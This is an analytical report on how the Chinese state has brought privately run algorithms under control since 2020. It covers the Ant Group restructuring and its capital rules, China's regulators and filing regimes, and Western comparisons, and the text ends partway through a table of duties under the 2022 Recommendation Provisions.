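# How states reassert control over privately run algorithmic infrastructure: China's record since 2020 and Western approaches

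## Private algorithms that a country depends on, and who regulates them in China

Algorithmic infrastructure means company-run automated systems that many people and firms depend on for payment, credit, information, work or AI services. In China, a small number of companies run most of these systems. Since 2020, the Chinese state has worked to bring them under its authority, first by intervening in individual companies, then through general rules for algorithms and, since 2023, through controls on generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video. Governments in the United States and Europe face a similar problem but have different powers.

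Whether a system is infrastructure depends on what people lose if it closes, as well as on how many use it. *第 57 次中国互联网络发展状况统计报告* (2026), the statistical report of the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), counted 573 million online game players and 630 million food delivery app users in December 2025. Players lose some amusement when a game closes, but when a delivery platform closes, riders lose their wages and restaurants lose a good part of their orders.

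### Four systems and what their owners hold

Online payment had 1.017 billion users in China at the end of 2025, by CNNIC's count. Ant Group's Alipay and Tencent's WeChat Pay dominate payment by mobile phone, according to The Star's *China's internet users near 1.1 billion* (2024). The owner of a payment app sees who bought what, from which shop and at what hour, while a central bank sees money move between institutions. Ant used such records to score its users' credit and decide whom to lend to, including people with little history at a bank. It can also close a shop's Alipay account, which removes one of the two main ways the shop's customers pay by phone.

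A news or video feed gives its owner a different advantage, which is reach. Short video had 1.074 billion users in China in December 2025, more than 95% of the country's internet users. The software uses what each person finishes or skips to pick their next item. A state broadcaster can show one bulletin to the whole country, but it cannot choose a different item for each viewer and learn within seconds whether they kept watching. The owner can also restrict a post's reach. According to CNNIC, WeChat's video service keeps content it classes as vulgar out of the pool from which it recommends. Such a post may stay online while hardly anyone sees it.

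In food delivery, a dispatch system matches orders with riders and sets the time allowed for each trip. The system's owner always knows where riders are, how fast they travel and how long they wait at restaurants. A labour inspector can visit a factory and look at the line, but much of a rider's workplace is software that a site visit doesn't reveal. Deactivating a rider's account amounts to dismissal, and a restaurant that drops far enough down the app's listing may get almost no orders.

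The chatbot is the newest of these systems. Generative AI passed 700 million users in China in the first half of 2026, more than half the population, according to the Xinhua news agency report *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人* (Wang, 2026). The three leading products in May 2026 were Doubao, with 382 million monthly users, Qwen, with 167 million, and DeepSeek, with 130 million (TechNode, 2026). About three quarters of users ask these products questions, so the owner learns what people want to know and gives them one answer where a search engine would give a page of links. Other firms build products on the models and may have no product left if the owner cuts off their access. The four systems have also begun to merge. Alipay, for example, now lets users pay inside a conversation with an AI model.

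The state has some payment infrastructure of its own. The People's Bank of China (PBOC), the central bank, issues a digital currency, and in July 2025 a single national gateway for cross-border QR-code payments began trial operation under its guidance. Neither gives the state the view of individual shops that the two payment companies have.

### Capacity and willingness

Political scientists use "state capacity" for a government's ability to carry out its policies, and have often measured it by tasks such as collecting taxes and keeping order. In *The autonomous power of the state*, the sociologist Michael Mann (1984) distinguished two kinds of state power. Despotic power is the range of things rulers can do without routinely negotiating with groups outside the state. Mann's example is a "Red Queen" who can shout "off with his head" and be obeyed at once, if the victim is nearby. Infrastructural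 power is the ability to reach into society and carry out decisions across the whole territory. Ancient emperors had great despotic power but little infrastructural power. A modern tax office uses infrastructural power when it collects tax from wages before workers receive them.

Combining the two dimensions gives four types of state. Mann placed medieval European states low on both, ancient empires such as Rome high on command but low on reach, and capitalist democracies low on command but high on reach. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union tended towards the fourth type, high on both, though Mann thought they had probably given up some reach to gain command, since neither mobilised its society for the Second World War as fully as Britain did. A state can therefore lose reach as it gains command, which may help explain cases where a Chinese regulator acts suddenly but the effect on the company's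 software is hard to find.

The same essay helps explain why a private algorithm can trouble even a strong state. Mann treats the techniques that let states reach into society, such as literacy, coinage and fast communication, as part of the general development of society and not specific to states. He was thinking of roads and telegraphs, but a payment app or a recommendation feed is arguably a technique of the same kind, owned by a company. A state that wants to use it or limit it has to go through that company.

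Applied to algorithmic infrastructure, state capacity is a state's ability to find out what a company's systems do, stop or change them, and make the changes last. Willingness is its readiness to use that ability even when doing so reduces its growth, revenue, technological standing or political support. A government with despotic power may still be unwilling to act against a company because it needs that company. Mann comes closest to the idea of willingness when he remarks that capitalist democracies are strong towards individuals but "feeble in relation to dominant groups". He explains this mainly by arguing that financiers and voters largely control the politicians.

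A regulator's inaction alone does not show whether it was unable or unwilling to act. If it uses a power against small firms but not against a large one that does the same thing, it is more likely to be unwilling, although a large firm's systems may also be harder to inspect. If it does act against the large firm and the old behaviour returns with a later software update, it may lack the capacity to enforce its decision. Capacity and willingness also affect each other over time, since a state that will not pay for technical inspectors in good years will not have them when it wants them.

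### Questions for judging an attempt at control

A government may order a delivery company to give its riders more time for each delivery. Whether the government thereby gains control of the dispatch system depends on the answers to five questions.

1. Can the state see what the system does? The company's own description of its software is weak evidence. A regulator's sample of real deadlines, or its own access to the code and data that set them, is much better.
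2. Can it stop the system? A legal power to suspend the service may be hard to use if riders would lose their income the same evening. The more a country depends on a system, the less credible the threat to switch it off.
3. Can it change how the system works? The evidence lies in the deadlines that riders actually receive. A public pledge or a new set of terms may leave those exactly as they were.
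4. Can it keep the system changed? Companies revise this kind of software all the time, so somebody has to measure again months later.
5. Does it do these things when they are costly to the state itself? Strictness towards a minor firm proves little. An order that survives a slowdown, or falls on a company the government regards as a national champion, proves more.

The answers need not agree. A state may be able to close a service within hours and have no idea how it ranks anything.

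### The regulators and the Party

China has no single AI regulator. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* describes a set of authorities that each act within an existing mandate, with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet and content regulator, in the coordinating role. Adding the bodies that supervise payments and transport gives this map:

| Body | What it covers |
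|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Online content, recommendation algorithms, generative AI; runs the filings for both kinds of system |
| People's Bank of China (PBOC) | Payments, credit reporting; until 2023 also financial holding companies |
| National Financial Regulatory Administration (until 2023 the China Banking and Insurance Regulatory Commission) | Banks and insurers, including their use of AI; since 2023 also financial holding companies |
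| State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) | Competition and consumer protection, including algorithmic discrimination and misleading claims about AI |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Telecoms and industrial policy; promotes AI and helps write its standards |
| Ministry of Public Security | Fraud, deepfake offences and other cybercrime |
| Ministry of Transport | Ride-hailing platforms |
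| National Development and Reform Commission | Economic planning; supports AI infrastructure |

These bodies often write rules together. Four departments issued the Recommendation Provisions, which cover algorithmic recommendation in internet services, and seven issued the Generative AI Measures, the interim rules on generative AI services, according to White & Case, an international law firm. Some of the signatories also have the job of making the industry grow, so the government is under internal pressure both to restrain these companies and to promote them. The law firm digest Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026) lists, for June 2026 alone, guidance from the financial regulator on the safe use of AI in banks and insurers, an industry ministry plan to spread AI through telecoms, and a decision by the securities regulator to widen a stock-market listing route. The Shanghai exchange then published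 guidelines for that route aimed at developers of large models.

The Communist Party stands above the ministries. Its Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs, sets internet policy. The commission's office and the CAC are the same body under two names, and CNNIC's footnotes credit some pages of cac.gov.cn to the Party commission's office and others to the state administration. A company that receives an order from the CAC is dealing with both the Party and the state. Departments do compete, much as Mann expected in an authoritarian state, where power runs through the command structure and groups therefore struggle to control it. When they cannot agree, the Party can settle the matter without a court or a vote.

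### Ranks of legal instrument

How much a regulator can demand, and how severely it can punish, depends partly on the rank of the legal document it relies on. The Legislation Law, which NPC Observer's *NPC 2023* (2023) calls the "statutory constitution" of Chinese lawmaking, determines who may issue each type of document. According to China Justice Observer's *China Laws Portal*, the Constitution ranks first, and laws rank above administrative regulations. The National People's Congress, China's legislature, or its Standing Committee passes laws, such as the Personal Information Protection Law. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues administrative regulations, such as the one that protects minors online. Ministries, the central bank and other State Council bodies issue departmental rules, which must be consistent with all higher-ranking documents. A department generally needs a basis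 in a higher-ranking document to add to companies' duties or reduce their rights.

Most of China's rules on algorithms sit on this lowest tier, including the Recommendation Provisions and the Generative AI Measures. English descriptions can misstate their rank. White & Case calls the Generative AI Measures an "administrative regulation", a term that Chinese law reserves for the State Council's rules, so the issuer's name is the safest guide. A departmental rule can create only modest fines by itself, so a regulator must use a law to impose heavier ones, such as the Personal Information Protection Law, which allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of a year's revenue.

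China has no general AI law. The legislature put one on its work plans for 2025 and 2026, Legal 500 reports, but has published no draft. In October 2025 it amended the Cybersecurity Law to add an article on AI, which sets no detailed duties but gives later rules a basis in statute.

National standards supply the technical detail. Those marked GB are mandatory, including GB 45438-2025, which specifies how companies must label AI-generated content. Those marked GB/T are recommendations, though regulators and companies widely use them to judge compliance. The national cybersecurity standards committee also publishes an AI Safety Governance Framework, which is not binding but has influenced later rules. Mills (2026) reports in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* that version 3.0, dated September 2026, extends to AI agents and open-source models.

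### Licence, filing and registration

A company that needs a licence must obtain it before operating, and the authority can refuse to grant it. Ride-hailing platforms need licences, and 395 held them at the end of 2025, according to CNNIC. In a filing (*beian*), the company submits prescribed information and a security self-assessment, and the regulator issues a filing number. For generative AI, filing works in practice much like prior approval, although it looks like mere notice. Registration (*dengji*) is a lighter procedure for applications that call a model that has already completed filing. By the end of 2025, 748 generative AI services had completed filing with the CAC, and its local offices had registered 435 applications.

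Translators do not distinguish between "filing" and "registration", so readers need the Chinese term to know which is meant. Chambers' *The Evolution and Imperatives of Artificial Intelligence Governance in China* describes the 2025 facial recognition rules as a filing regime in one passage, but in another says companies must "register" once they store the faces of more than 100,000 people.

### Timeline, 2020 to 2026

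The dates for most of the rules below come from White & Case, Chambers and Legal 500. Legal 500 calls China's approach "small-incision" legislation, in which the state adopts a narrow rule for each technology as it becomes a problem, on top of general laws on data and cybersecurity.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| November 2020 | Regulators halt Ant Group's stock-market listing |
| 2021 | The Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law take effect |
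| March 2022 | The Recommendation Provisions take effect and bring in a register of algorithms |
| January 2023 | Rules on "deep synthesis", which covers deepfakes and other synthetic media, take effect |
| August 2023 | The Generative AI Measures take effect |
| 2024 | The CAC runs a campaign on platform algorithms; the first AI Safety Governance Framework appears |
| September 2025 | Labelling of AI-generated content becomes compulsory |
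| October 2025 | The legislature adds AI to the Cybersecurity Law |
| March 2026 | Rules on ethics review of AI take effect |
| April 2026 | The CAC opens a national campaign against unlawful AI applications, including ones that skipped filing |
| July 2026 | Rules on AI companions take effect |
| September 2026 | Version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework appears |

### What "Western" covers

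"Western" here means the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, which differ from one another almost as much as they differ from China. The EU has one broad statute, the AI Act. Its transparency duties took effect on 2 August 2026, but Mills reports that in July the EU had postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Britain has preferred a flexible framework that relies on each sector's own laws. The US federal government has relied mainly on laws that predate generative AI, and individual states have gone further. California's SB 53, which regulates developers of the most advanced models, has been in force since 1 January 2026 and carries penalties of up to $1 million.

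## Bringing financial platforms under bank-style rules

Chinese regulators took on Ant Group first, halting its stock-market listing in November 2020 and ending the case in July 2023 with a fine of 7.12 billion yuan. Through Alipay, Ant arranged more consumer credit online than any other company in China, while banks supplied nearly all the money. Ant therefore had great influence over who could borrow but held very little capital against the loans, meaning the owners' money that takes the first losses when loans go bad. Much of what the state did to Ant in those three years was meant to make it carry more of that risk.

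### How joint lending worked

Ant offered consumers credit inside Alipay through Huabei, which worked like a virtual credit card, and Jiebei, which made short-term cash loans. About 500 million people borrowed in the year to June 2020, mainly young consumers with no credit card or a low limit, according to The Standard's *Focus on lending*. Small businesses borrowed through MYbank, an online bank in which Ant held 30%.

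In its prospectus of October 2020, Ant Group set out the steps in a small-business loan that MYbank made jointly with another bank:

1. The shop owner asks for credit in the app.
2. MYbank scores the applicant, using Ant's customer data and technology, and recommends a credit limit and terms.
3. The partner bank receives the recommendation with some anonymised credit data, makes its own assessment, and approves, rejects or changes the terms.
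4. When the shop owner draws on the credit, the partner bank checks again and pays out its share.
5. Repayments come in mainly through the borrower's account at MYbank.
6. The partner bank pays a "technology service fee", set as a percentage of the interest.

Consumer loans followed the same pattern, with Ant finding the borrower and partner institutions underwriting the loan. Formally, the bank made an independent decision at step 3, but it relied partly on parameters that Ant supplied. A small city bank had little other information about an applicant who lived a thousand kilometres away and had never held a credit card, so Ant's score probably determined the outcome in many of these cases.

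By 30 June 2020 Ant's lending platform had about 1.7 trillion yuan of consumer loans and 0.4 trillion yuan of small-business loans outstanding, and it worked with about 100 banks. Ant's own licensed subsidiaries carried about 2% of the total, so Ant would bear the losses on only that share. Partner institutions had underwritten the rest, or Ant had securitised it by bundling loans together and selling investors the right to the repayments. S&P Global reported that the business brought in 28.59 billion yuan in the first half of 2020, or 39.4% of Ant's revenue. Annualised, that is roughly 2.7% of the loan balance.

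Few of the loans were going bad, even during the pandemic. In the first nine months of 2020, the share of small-business credit more than 30 days overdue never rose above 2.72%. Regulators were concerned instead that Ant earned more when it arranged more loans, and that if its scoring turned out to be wrong in a deep recession, about 100 banks would discover the same mistake at the same time.

### The speech, the draft and the halted listing

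Regulators began tightening the rules before Ant's founder, Jack Ma, said anything in public. On 11 September 2020 the PBOC issued rules for financial holding companies, parent companies that own several kinds of financial firm. Five days later the banking regulator limited microlenders' debt to a multiple of their net assets. A South China Morning Post chronology gives both dates and reports that the listing committee of Shanghai's Star Market approved Ant's share sale on 18 September.

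Ma spoke at the Bund Summit, a finance conference in Shanghai, on 24 October. "The game in the future is about innovation, not just regulatory skills," he said, as translated in Fortune (2020). He compared the Basel Accords, the international agreements on bank capital, to a club for old people, and accused Chinese banks of thinking like pawnshops. In a recorded address to the same conference, Vice-President Wang Qishan urged the financial industry to avoid speculation and concentrate on preventing risk. Ant was then less than two weeks from raising about $37 billion in Shanghai and Hong Kong, in what would have been the world's largest initial public offering.

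On 2 November the PBOC and the banking regulator published draft rules on online microlending. The same day, the PBOC and three other financial regulators summoned Ma and Ant's executives. On 3 November, two days before trading was due to begin, the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing, citing "changes in the fintech supervisory environment" (Roxburgh, 2020). Ant called off the Hong Kong sale too.

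The draft would have required an online microlender to put up at least 30% of every loan it funded jointly with a bank. According to the law firm Han Kun's 2020 commentary *七“严”绝“剧”*, a microlender would also have needed 5 billion yuan of paid-up capital to lend in more than one province, and could have lent an individual no more than 300,000 yuan or a third of their average yearly income, whichever was lower. Han Kun expected only a few of the roughly 250 companies with online microlending licences to be able to keep lending nationally.

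This draft never took effect. China Justice Observer's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Online Microfinance Business* (2020) lists it as not yet in force. The 30% rule that did take effect is in a notice that the banking regulator sent to banks on 19 February 2021, available in English as DigiChina's *Notice Concerning Further Standardizing Commercial Banks’ Internet Lending Operations* (2021). The notice regulates the banks' side of these loans. When a bank and a partner fund an online loan together, the partner must supply at least 30% of it, a requirement that has applied to new loans since 1 January 2022. A bank's joint loans may not exceed 25% of the bank's core capital with any one partner, or half of its total lending with all partners combined. The notice also bars local banks from lending online outside their home region and bans all banks from outsourcing the key parts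 of risk control.

The two measures applied to different companies, which matters to anyone copying the policy. The microlending draft would have bound the hundreds of companies that held local licences. The February notice bound banks, which the regulator already inspected, and so reached the platforms through their funding.

### What the regulators demanded

Four financial regulators summoned Ant again on 26 December 2020. Pan Gongsheng, then a deputy governor of the PBOC, announced five demands, which the central bank published in English as *PBC Deputy Governor Pan Gongsheng Answers Press Questions on Regulatory Talks*. Ant had to return to its origins in payments, obtain a licence for personal credit reporting, set up a financial holding company with adequate capital, correct its lending, insurance and wealth management, and run its securities and fund businesses lawfully. Pan also accused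 the company of defying regulators and shutting out rivals.

At a third meeting, on 12 April 2021, regulators turned these into specific tasks. According to the translation in Caixin's *PBOC Q&A* (2021), Ant had to disconnect Alipay from its "improper connection" to Huabei and Jiebei and stop embedding credit in the payment process. It also had to collect only the personal data that was lawful and necessary, and shrink Yu'e Bao, the huge money-market fund in which Alipay users keep spare cash. Ant had planned to put its licensed businesses under one subsidiary, which would apply to become a financial holding company. The line-by-line translation in Pekingnology's *On Ant Group and 34 tech companies* (2021) shows that regulators now wanted the whole group to apply. They would then supervise the parent and its dealings with every affiliate, rather than just the financial arm.

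Consumer lending was the first business to come under bank-style rules. In June 2021 the banking regulator let Ant open a consumer finance company in Chongqing with 8 billion yuan of capital. Such companies may lend only a little over ten times their capital, according to Yicai Global's *Ant’s New Consumer Finance Unit Is Greenlit*. Ant's two old microlenders were to leave the market within a year.

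On 24 December 2021 Ant announced a plan to add 22 billion yuan of capital, which would have brought the company's total to 30 billion, as GlobalCapital's *Time is running out for Ant* reports. Three weeks later the state-owned asset manager China Cinda pulled out of the deal. At the end of 2022 regulators approved an increase less than half the planned size, which took the total to 18.5 billion yuan. Without it, Ant would have had to cut back its lending, according to South China Morning Post's *Ant Group expands capital base of consumer finance unit*.

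Ant's credit-scoring business, Zhima Credit, was licensed to rate companies but not to report on individuals' credit. In November 2021 the PBOC accepted an application from Qiantang Credit, a new joint venture in which Ant and a state-owned company, Zhejiang Tourism Investment Group, would each hold 35%.

Ma then lost control of Ant. When Ant issued its prospectus, two partnerships held 50.52% of its shares, and one small company, Hangzhou Yunbo, ran both. Ma owned only 34% of Yunbo, but an agreement with its other three owners gave him the final say. In January 2023 Ant announced that its shareholders would vote independently, which cut Ma's share of the votes from more than half to about 6%.

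Chinese authorities fined Ant Group $984 million on 7 July 2023. The PBOC cited violations in corporate governance, consumer protection, payments, anti-money-laundering controls and fund sales, according to Caixin's *Ant Group Hit With $984 Million Fine as Years-Long Overhaul Wraps Up* (2023). On the same day the authorities fined Tenpay, Tencent's payment company, 2.4 billion yuan, partly for the way it managed customer data. They also fined Ping An Bank, the insurer PICC Property and Casualty and the state-owned Postal Savings Bank. Before Ant's fine was announced, Reuters had reported a figure of about 5 billion yuan in April and later one of at least 8 billion, according to Xu's *China Ends Ant Group’s Regulatory Revamp With Fine of $984M* (2023).

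### What the capital rule cost

A calculation with 2020 figures shows how much the 30% rule changed. Ant's consumer loans totaled 1.73 trillion yuan in June 2020, according to The Standard. The calculation assumes that all of them were joint loans and that Ant had to hold one yuan of capital for every ten it lent from its own funds, which is close to the limit for a consumer finance company.

| Step | Billion yuan |
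|---|---|
| Consumer loans made through Ant | 1,730 |
| Ant's own share at 2% | 35 |
| Ant's own share at 30% | 519 |
| Capital needed to lend 519 billion | 52 |
| Capital of the new consumer finance company in June 2021 | 8 |
| Total joint lending that 8 billion of capital supports | 267 |

The new company had 8 billion yuan of capital but needed 52 billion to carry on the old business at the old size. With 8 billion it could lend about 80 billion itself, and if it funded 30% of each loan, that would support 267 billion of joint lending, or 15% of the 2020 total. Ant's old microlenders had more capital, but they would also have fallen short, by about 16 billion. They had about 170 billion yuan of securitised loans outstanding, according to Daily Maverick, and Forkast put this kind of debt at 4.7 times their capital, which implies capital of about 36 billion.

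The calculation is heavily simplified. Some of the loans may have had a single funder, and the 30% rule would not apply to those. Bank rules also commonly count small retail loans at 75% of their value, which lowers the capital needed to about 39 billion yuan. The new company would still be short by more than 30 billion yuan.

The fine, by comparison, equalled about six weeks of Ant's lending revenue in early 2020. Ant paid it once, regardless of how much it lent afterwards, whereas the capital requirement grows with every loan. Unlike money paid as a fine, capital still earns a return, but the owners have to supply it and can't use it for anything else. Unlike a technology company that collects fees, a lender that funds 30% of each loan can't double its lending without asking its shareholders for more money.

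The rule also made Ant bear more of the losses from bad scoring. If 3% of joint loans default and nothing is recovered, Ant loses 6 fen per 100 yuan lent when it has funded 2% of the total, and 90 fen when it has funded 30%. The regulator can achieve this without examining the scoring model, which is a considerable advantage when it lacks the staff to do so.

Ant became a large regulated lender after its restructuring, although analysts quoted in the Financial Times article *Ant ordered to restructure by Chinese regulators* had warned in 2021 that the process could reduce it to a payments company. In 2020 Ant's own units carried about 43 billion yuan of loans. At the end of 2024 its consumer finance company had assets of 313.75 billion yuan and had made a yearly profit of 3.05 billion, according to Caixin's *Ant Consumer Finance Taps Into Bond Market* (2025). In August 2025 the company was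 selling its first bonds, with a top credit rating.

Platforms can avoid the 30% rule, however, because it applies only when they put money into the loan. In loan facilitation (*zhudai*), a bank funds the whole loan and pays the platform to find and score the borrower, so the platform needs no capital for it. This returns the platform to something like Ant's position in 2020, and regulators have spent much of the time since 2025 dealing with this arrangement.

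### Four ways to reach a financial platform

To regulate a company like Ant, a government can separate payments from credit scoring, move the data to a licensed credit bureau, impose capital requirements, or change who controls the company, and China tried all four.

Separation is meant to stop a payment company from using its position at the checkout to sell its own loans. Ant had to give users more choice of how to pay, and it rebranded bank-funded loans so that borrowers could tell them from Huabei. The weakness of this tool is that data use is harder to inspect than the payment screen. An inspector can check in an afternoon whether Huabei is still the default payment method. Finding out whether payment records still feed the lending model requires examining databases, and the data use can change without any change on the screen.

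Rules in force since January 2022 require lenders to get personal credit information from licensed bureaus, so a platform should no longer send it straight to a bank. The two bureaus licensed at that time, Baihang and Pudao, could stand between Ant and its partners even though Ant's own joint venture had no licence. But a platform can comply in form by sending the bureau only a finished score or a few fields and keeping the underlying records, which leaves the bureau just passing on what it receives. Signs of this would be a bureau that cannot produce its own score, or a bank that cannot explain a loan refusal without calling the platform. Ant had a reputation for withholding data. Pekingnology cited a March 2021 Financial Times report, based on unnamed sources, that the company was resisting pressure to share more customer data.

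Capital rules require the least work from a regulator's technical staff, because accountants can check compliance. They fail when platforms move their business into a form the rules don't count, as happened with loan facilitation. A regulator should therefore track the total credit a platform arranges as well as the amount on its balance sheet. If the total doesn't fall but the platform's own share does, the risk has moved back to the banks.

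Changing control affects who answers to the regulator but does little to the software, since a company with ten independent voters can run the same scoring model as a company with one founder. A change of control also starts a waiting period before the company can list. Caixin's *Ant Group Has Passed Hong Kong IPO Waiting Period* (2025) reported that Ant had passed Hong Kong's waiting period by May 2025.

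### What Ant completed and what it did not

Ant declared its rectification complete on the day of the fine. The list of demands gives a more mixed result.

| Demand or change | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Move consumer lending into a company with bank-style capital | Done: licensed in June 2021, with more capital since |
| Cut improper links between Alipay and lending | Partly done: clearer labels and more choice, but Alipay still offers credit |
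| Shrink Yu'e Bao | Done: Ant's own fund fell below 1 trillion yuan in 2021 |
| Close Xianghubao, a mutual-aid scheme for medical costs that regulators saw as unlicensed insurance | Done |
| End Ma's control | Done in January 2023, though it was not among the published demands |
| Obtain a personal credit-reporting licence | Not done: application since 2021 |
| Become a licensed financial holding company | Not done |

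Ant appears not to have received either the credit-reporting licence or the holding company licence. The credit-reporting licence is arguably less urgent, since Ant can work through other bureaus. The holding company licence matters more because it would give one regulator authority over the whole group's capital and internal transactions. Without it, the state supervises Ant's lender, payment company and fund manager separately. A government reorganisation may explain part of the delay. In 2023 responsibility for the holding company licence passed from the PBOC, which had run the case for three years, to the new National Financial Regulatory Administration.

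Meanwhile, Ant has been raising money for businesses that face lighter financial rules in China, or none. Its Singapore-based arm, Ant International, raised about $1.2 billion in July 2026 from Ant, Alibaba and institutional investors (Liu, 2026, *Fintech firm Ant International raises US$1.2b to fuel global growth*). The magazine Caijing (2026), in *蚂蚁分拆融资启幕*, reported that three other units were seeking outside money within the same two weeks: the database maker OceanBase, the business software company Ant Digital Technologies, and Ant Lingbo. OceanBase and Ant Digital hold no financial licences. One technology investor told the magazine that a fintech company might be worth about 30 times its annual profit and an AI company more than 80 times, which would give Ant a strong reason to grow outside finance.

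Ant Digital also sells Ant's credit-scoring skills to banks as risk software. This business puts no loans on Ant's books, and no capital rule limits it. But Caijing's sources said its market was shrinking because regulators kept tightening loan facilitation.

The main rule is a notice that the National Financial Regulatory Administration issued in April 2025, effective 1 October. A bank must publish a list of the platforms it works with and may not take loans from any other platform. It must count the platform's fees as part of the borrower's total cost, which stops lenders from hiding a high interest rate in a service charge. By the end of 2025 regulators had also moved to cap the rates of microlenders and consumer finance companies. They had also ordered six large travel platforms, which sell loans at booking as Alipay did at checkout but on a smaller scale, to stop misleading loan marketing,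 as Caixin reported.

In September 2026 Ant merged its Alipay, Digital Payments and Zhima Credit units into a single Alipay Business Group. Yicai Global's *Ant Restructures Alipay to Speed Up Agentic Commerce Layout* (2026) reports that the company did this to prepare for AI agents that shop and pay for their users. Five years after regulators told Ant to separate payments from credit, one executive runs both payments and credit scoring. This does not necessarily violate the 2021 order, which targeted loans inside the payment process and unlicensed credit reporting, and Huabei and Jiebei remain in the consumer finance company. But an AI agent that chooses how its user pays is a new place to embed credit, and labels on a payment screen will do little if the user never sees the screen. To know whether the separation has lasted, a regulator would need to check which records Zhima can now access.

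### Europe and the United States

In April 2021 Pan presented China's approach as part of a common trend, citing the EU's data protection law, American antitrust investigations and a German competition reform. He said regulators elsewhere also followed the principle of applying the same rules to the same services. None of his examples requires a technology company to hold capital against loans.

The EU's closest equivalent is the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which aims to keep financial firms' technology running and secure and does not govern who gets a loan. The Act has applied since January 2025 and lets the three European financial supervisors designate technology suppliers as critical to banks and insurers. In November 2025 they named 19, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. A lead supervisor can demand documents, inspect premises and make recommendations,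 and can charge a supplier that refuses to cooperate up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay. If a supplier ignores a recommendation, national authorities can, as a last resort, make banks stop using it. This power works through the banks, much like China's February 2021 notice.

The EU regulates lending through other laws. Its revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026, brings most buy-now-pay-later products under consumer credit rules. The AI Act classifies the credit scoring of individuals as high-risk, but the EU has postponed the resulting duties to December 2027. A European company like Ant would have separate supervisors for its payments, credit and software, and no authority could order it to restructure all three at once.

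In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau tried to bring the largest payment apps under regular inspection. Its rule of November 2024 covered non-bank apps that handled more than 50 million transactions a year, and the bureau expected it to reach seven companies. Inspectors could have examined the apps for privacy failures, fraud and wrongful account closures before any complaint reached a court. Congress repealed the rule, and President Trump signed the repeal in May 2025. The repeal also bars the bureau from issuing a substantially similar rule unless Congress authorises it. The bureau can still sue payment companies that break consumer law, and the states license companies that transmit money.

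American officials therefore had the technical means and the legal power to examine these companies, but elected politicians removed much of that power. China's regulators faced no such veto after November 2020. The capital rule did meet a different kind of resistance, because Ant's planned capital increase depended on investors and one of the largest, a state-owned company, withdrew.

### Financial risk or politics

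Caixin's *What Blew Up the Ant Group IPO?* (2020) noted that much of the Western press saw the halted listing as punishment for Ma's speech. The other explanation is that regulators faced a real financial risk and acted before the public bought shares in Ant.

The September 2020 rules support the financial explanation. Regulators had already limited microlenders' debt and announced the holding company rules before Ma spoke, and Ant's securitised debt was 4.7 times its capital, above the new limit of four. Caixin's *What You Need to Know About Ant Group's Suspended IPO* (2021) pointed out that Ant had warned investors in its prospectus that new regulation could raise its costs and slow its growth. The treatment of other companies also fits this explanation. In April 2021 the regulators summoned 13 more platforms with financial businesses, including Tencent, JD.com and ByteDance, and the 2023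 fines included a state-owned bank and a state-owned insurer. Pekingnology's *Detailed breakdown of PBoC deputy governor's Q&A on Ant Group* (2020) argued that the demands were too technical to be a persecution. Pan asked Ant to correct its businesses and did not mention a break-up or criminal charges.

The timing is harder to explain in this way. The Shanghai listing committee approved the share sale two days after the debt limit came out, so the officials involved already knew about Ant's leverage. The speech and the microlending draft came between that approval and the halt, and regulators never brought the draft into force. If the 30% requirement was urgent enough to stop the world's largest share sale two days before the listing, it is odd that the version for banks took another 14 months to apply. That November, the Wall Street Journal cited officials as saying that Xi Jinping had personally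 decided to halt the listing. Pan's statements in December and April both opened with the Party's instruction to prevent the "disorderly expansion of capital", a phrase about the power of private companies that banking law does not define.

The two explanations probably account for different parts of the case. Concern about risk explains the content of the demands, most of which a bank supervisor in any country would recognise. Politics explains the timing. In October 2020, regulators could have informed investors about the capital rules by requiring an amended prospectus and a lower share price, without stopping the sale. Politics also better explains Ma's loss of control, which does not make loans safer.

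Ma gave up control within 27 months of his speech, but the holding company licence, which would do most to contain the group's overall financial risk, is still outstanding six years after the rules that require it. A change of regulator and the complexity of Ant's structure could account for some of the delay, but a government mainly worried about systemic risk would have had good reason to complete the licensing first.

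## Setting duties for recommendation, pricing and dispatch algorithms

While regulators were restructuring Ant, the CAC was writing rules for every company's algorithms. It published a draft in August 2021, and the final Recommendation Provisions took effect on 1 March 2022. Ant's capital requirement limited how much it could lend based on its scores but did not regulate the scoring. The Provisions regulate the software itself, including what it may recommend, what users can switch off and how companies may apply it to workers and shoppers.

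### What a company has to do

Article 2 of the *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022, translated by Toner, Creemers and Webster) covers five kinds of algorithm: those that generate or synthesise content, personalise feeds, produce rankings such as hot-search lists, filter searches, and dispatch work or make decisions. The same rules therefore apply to a video app, a search engine and a delivery company. Article 2 refers to algorithms that provide information to "users", which must include delivery riders, since a dispatch system provides information to hardly anyone else.

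| Article | Duty | Fine in the Provisions? |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Review models regularly; build none that lead users into addiction or excessive spending | Yes |
| 14 | Do not hide information, over-recommend it or manipulate rankings to influence public opinion or evade supervision | Yes |
| 16 | Tell users clearly that an algorithm is at work; publish its basic principles, purpose and main mechanisms | Yes |
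| 17 | Offer an option that ignores personal characteristics, or a convenient off switch; let users choose or delete profile tags; explain uses that greatly affect users | Yes |
| 22 | Run a complaints channel with stated reply times | Yes |
| 6, 11 | Promote "mainstream" values, and display matching content on front pages, hot-search lists and pop-ups | No |
| 18 | Offer modes suited to minors; do not push content that encourages dangerous imitation; do not lead minors into addiction | No |
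| 19 | Adapt services to older people's needs, such as travel and medical care; watch for fraud against them | No |
| 20 | Protect workers' pay and rest; improve the algorithms for order allocation, pay, hours, rewards and penalties | No |
| 21 | Do not use shoppers' preferences or habits to impose unreasonable differences in price or other terms | No |

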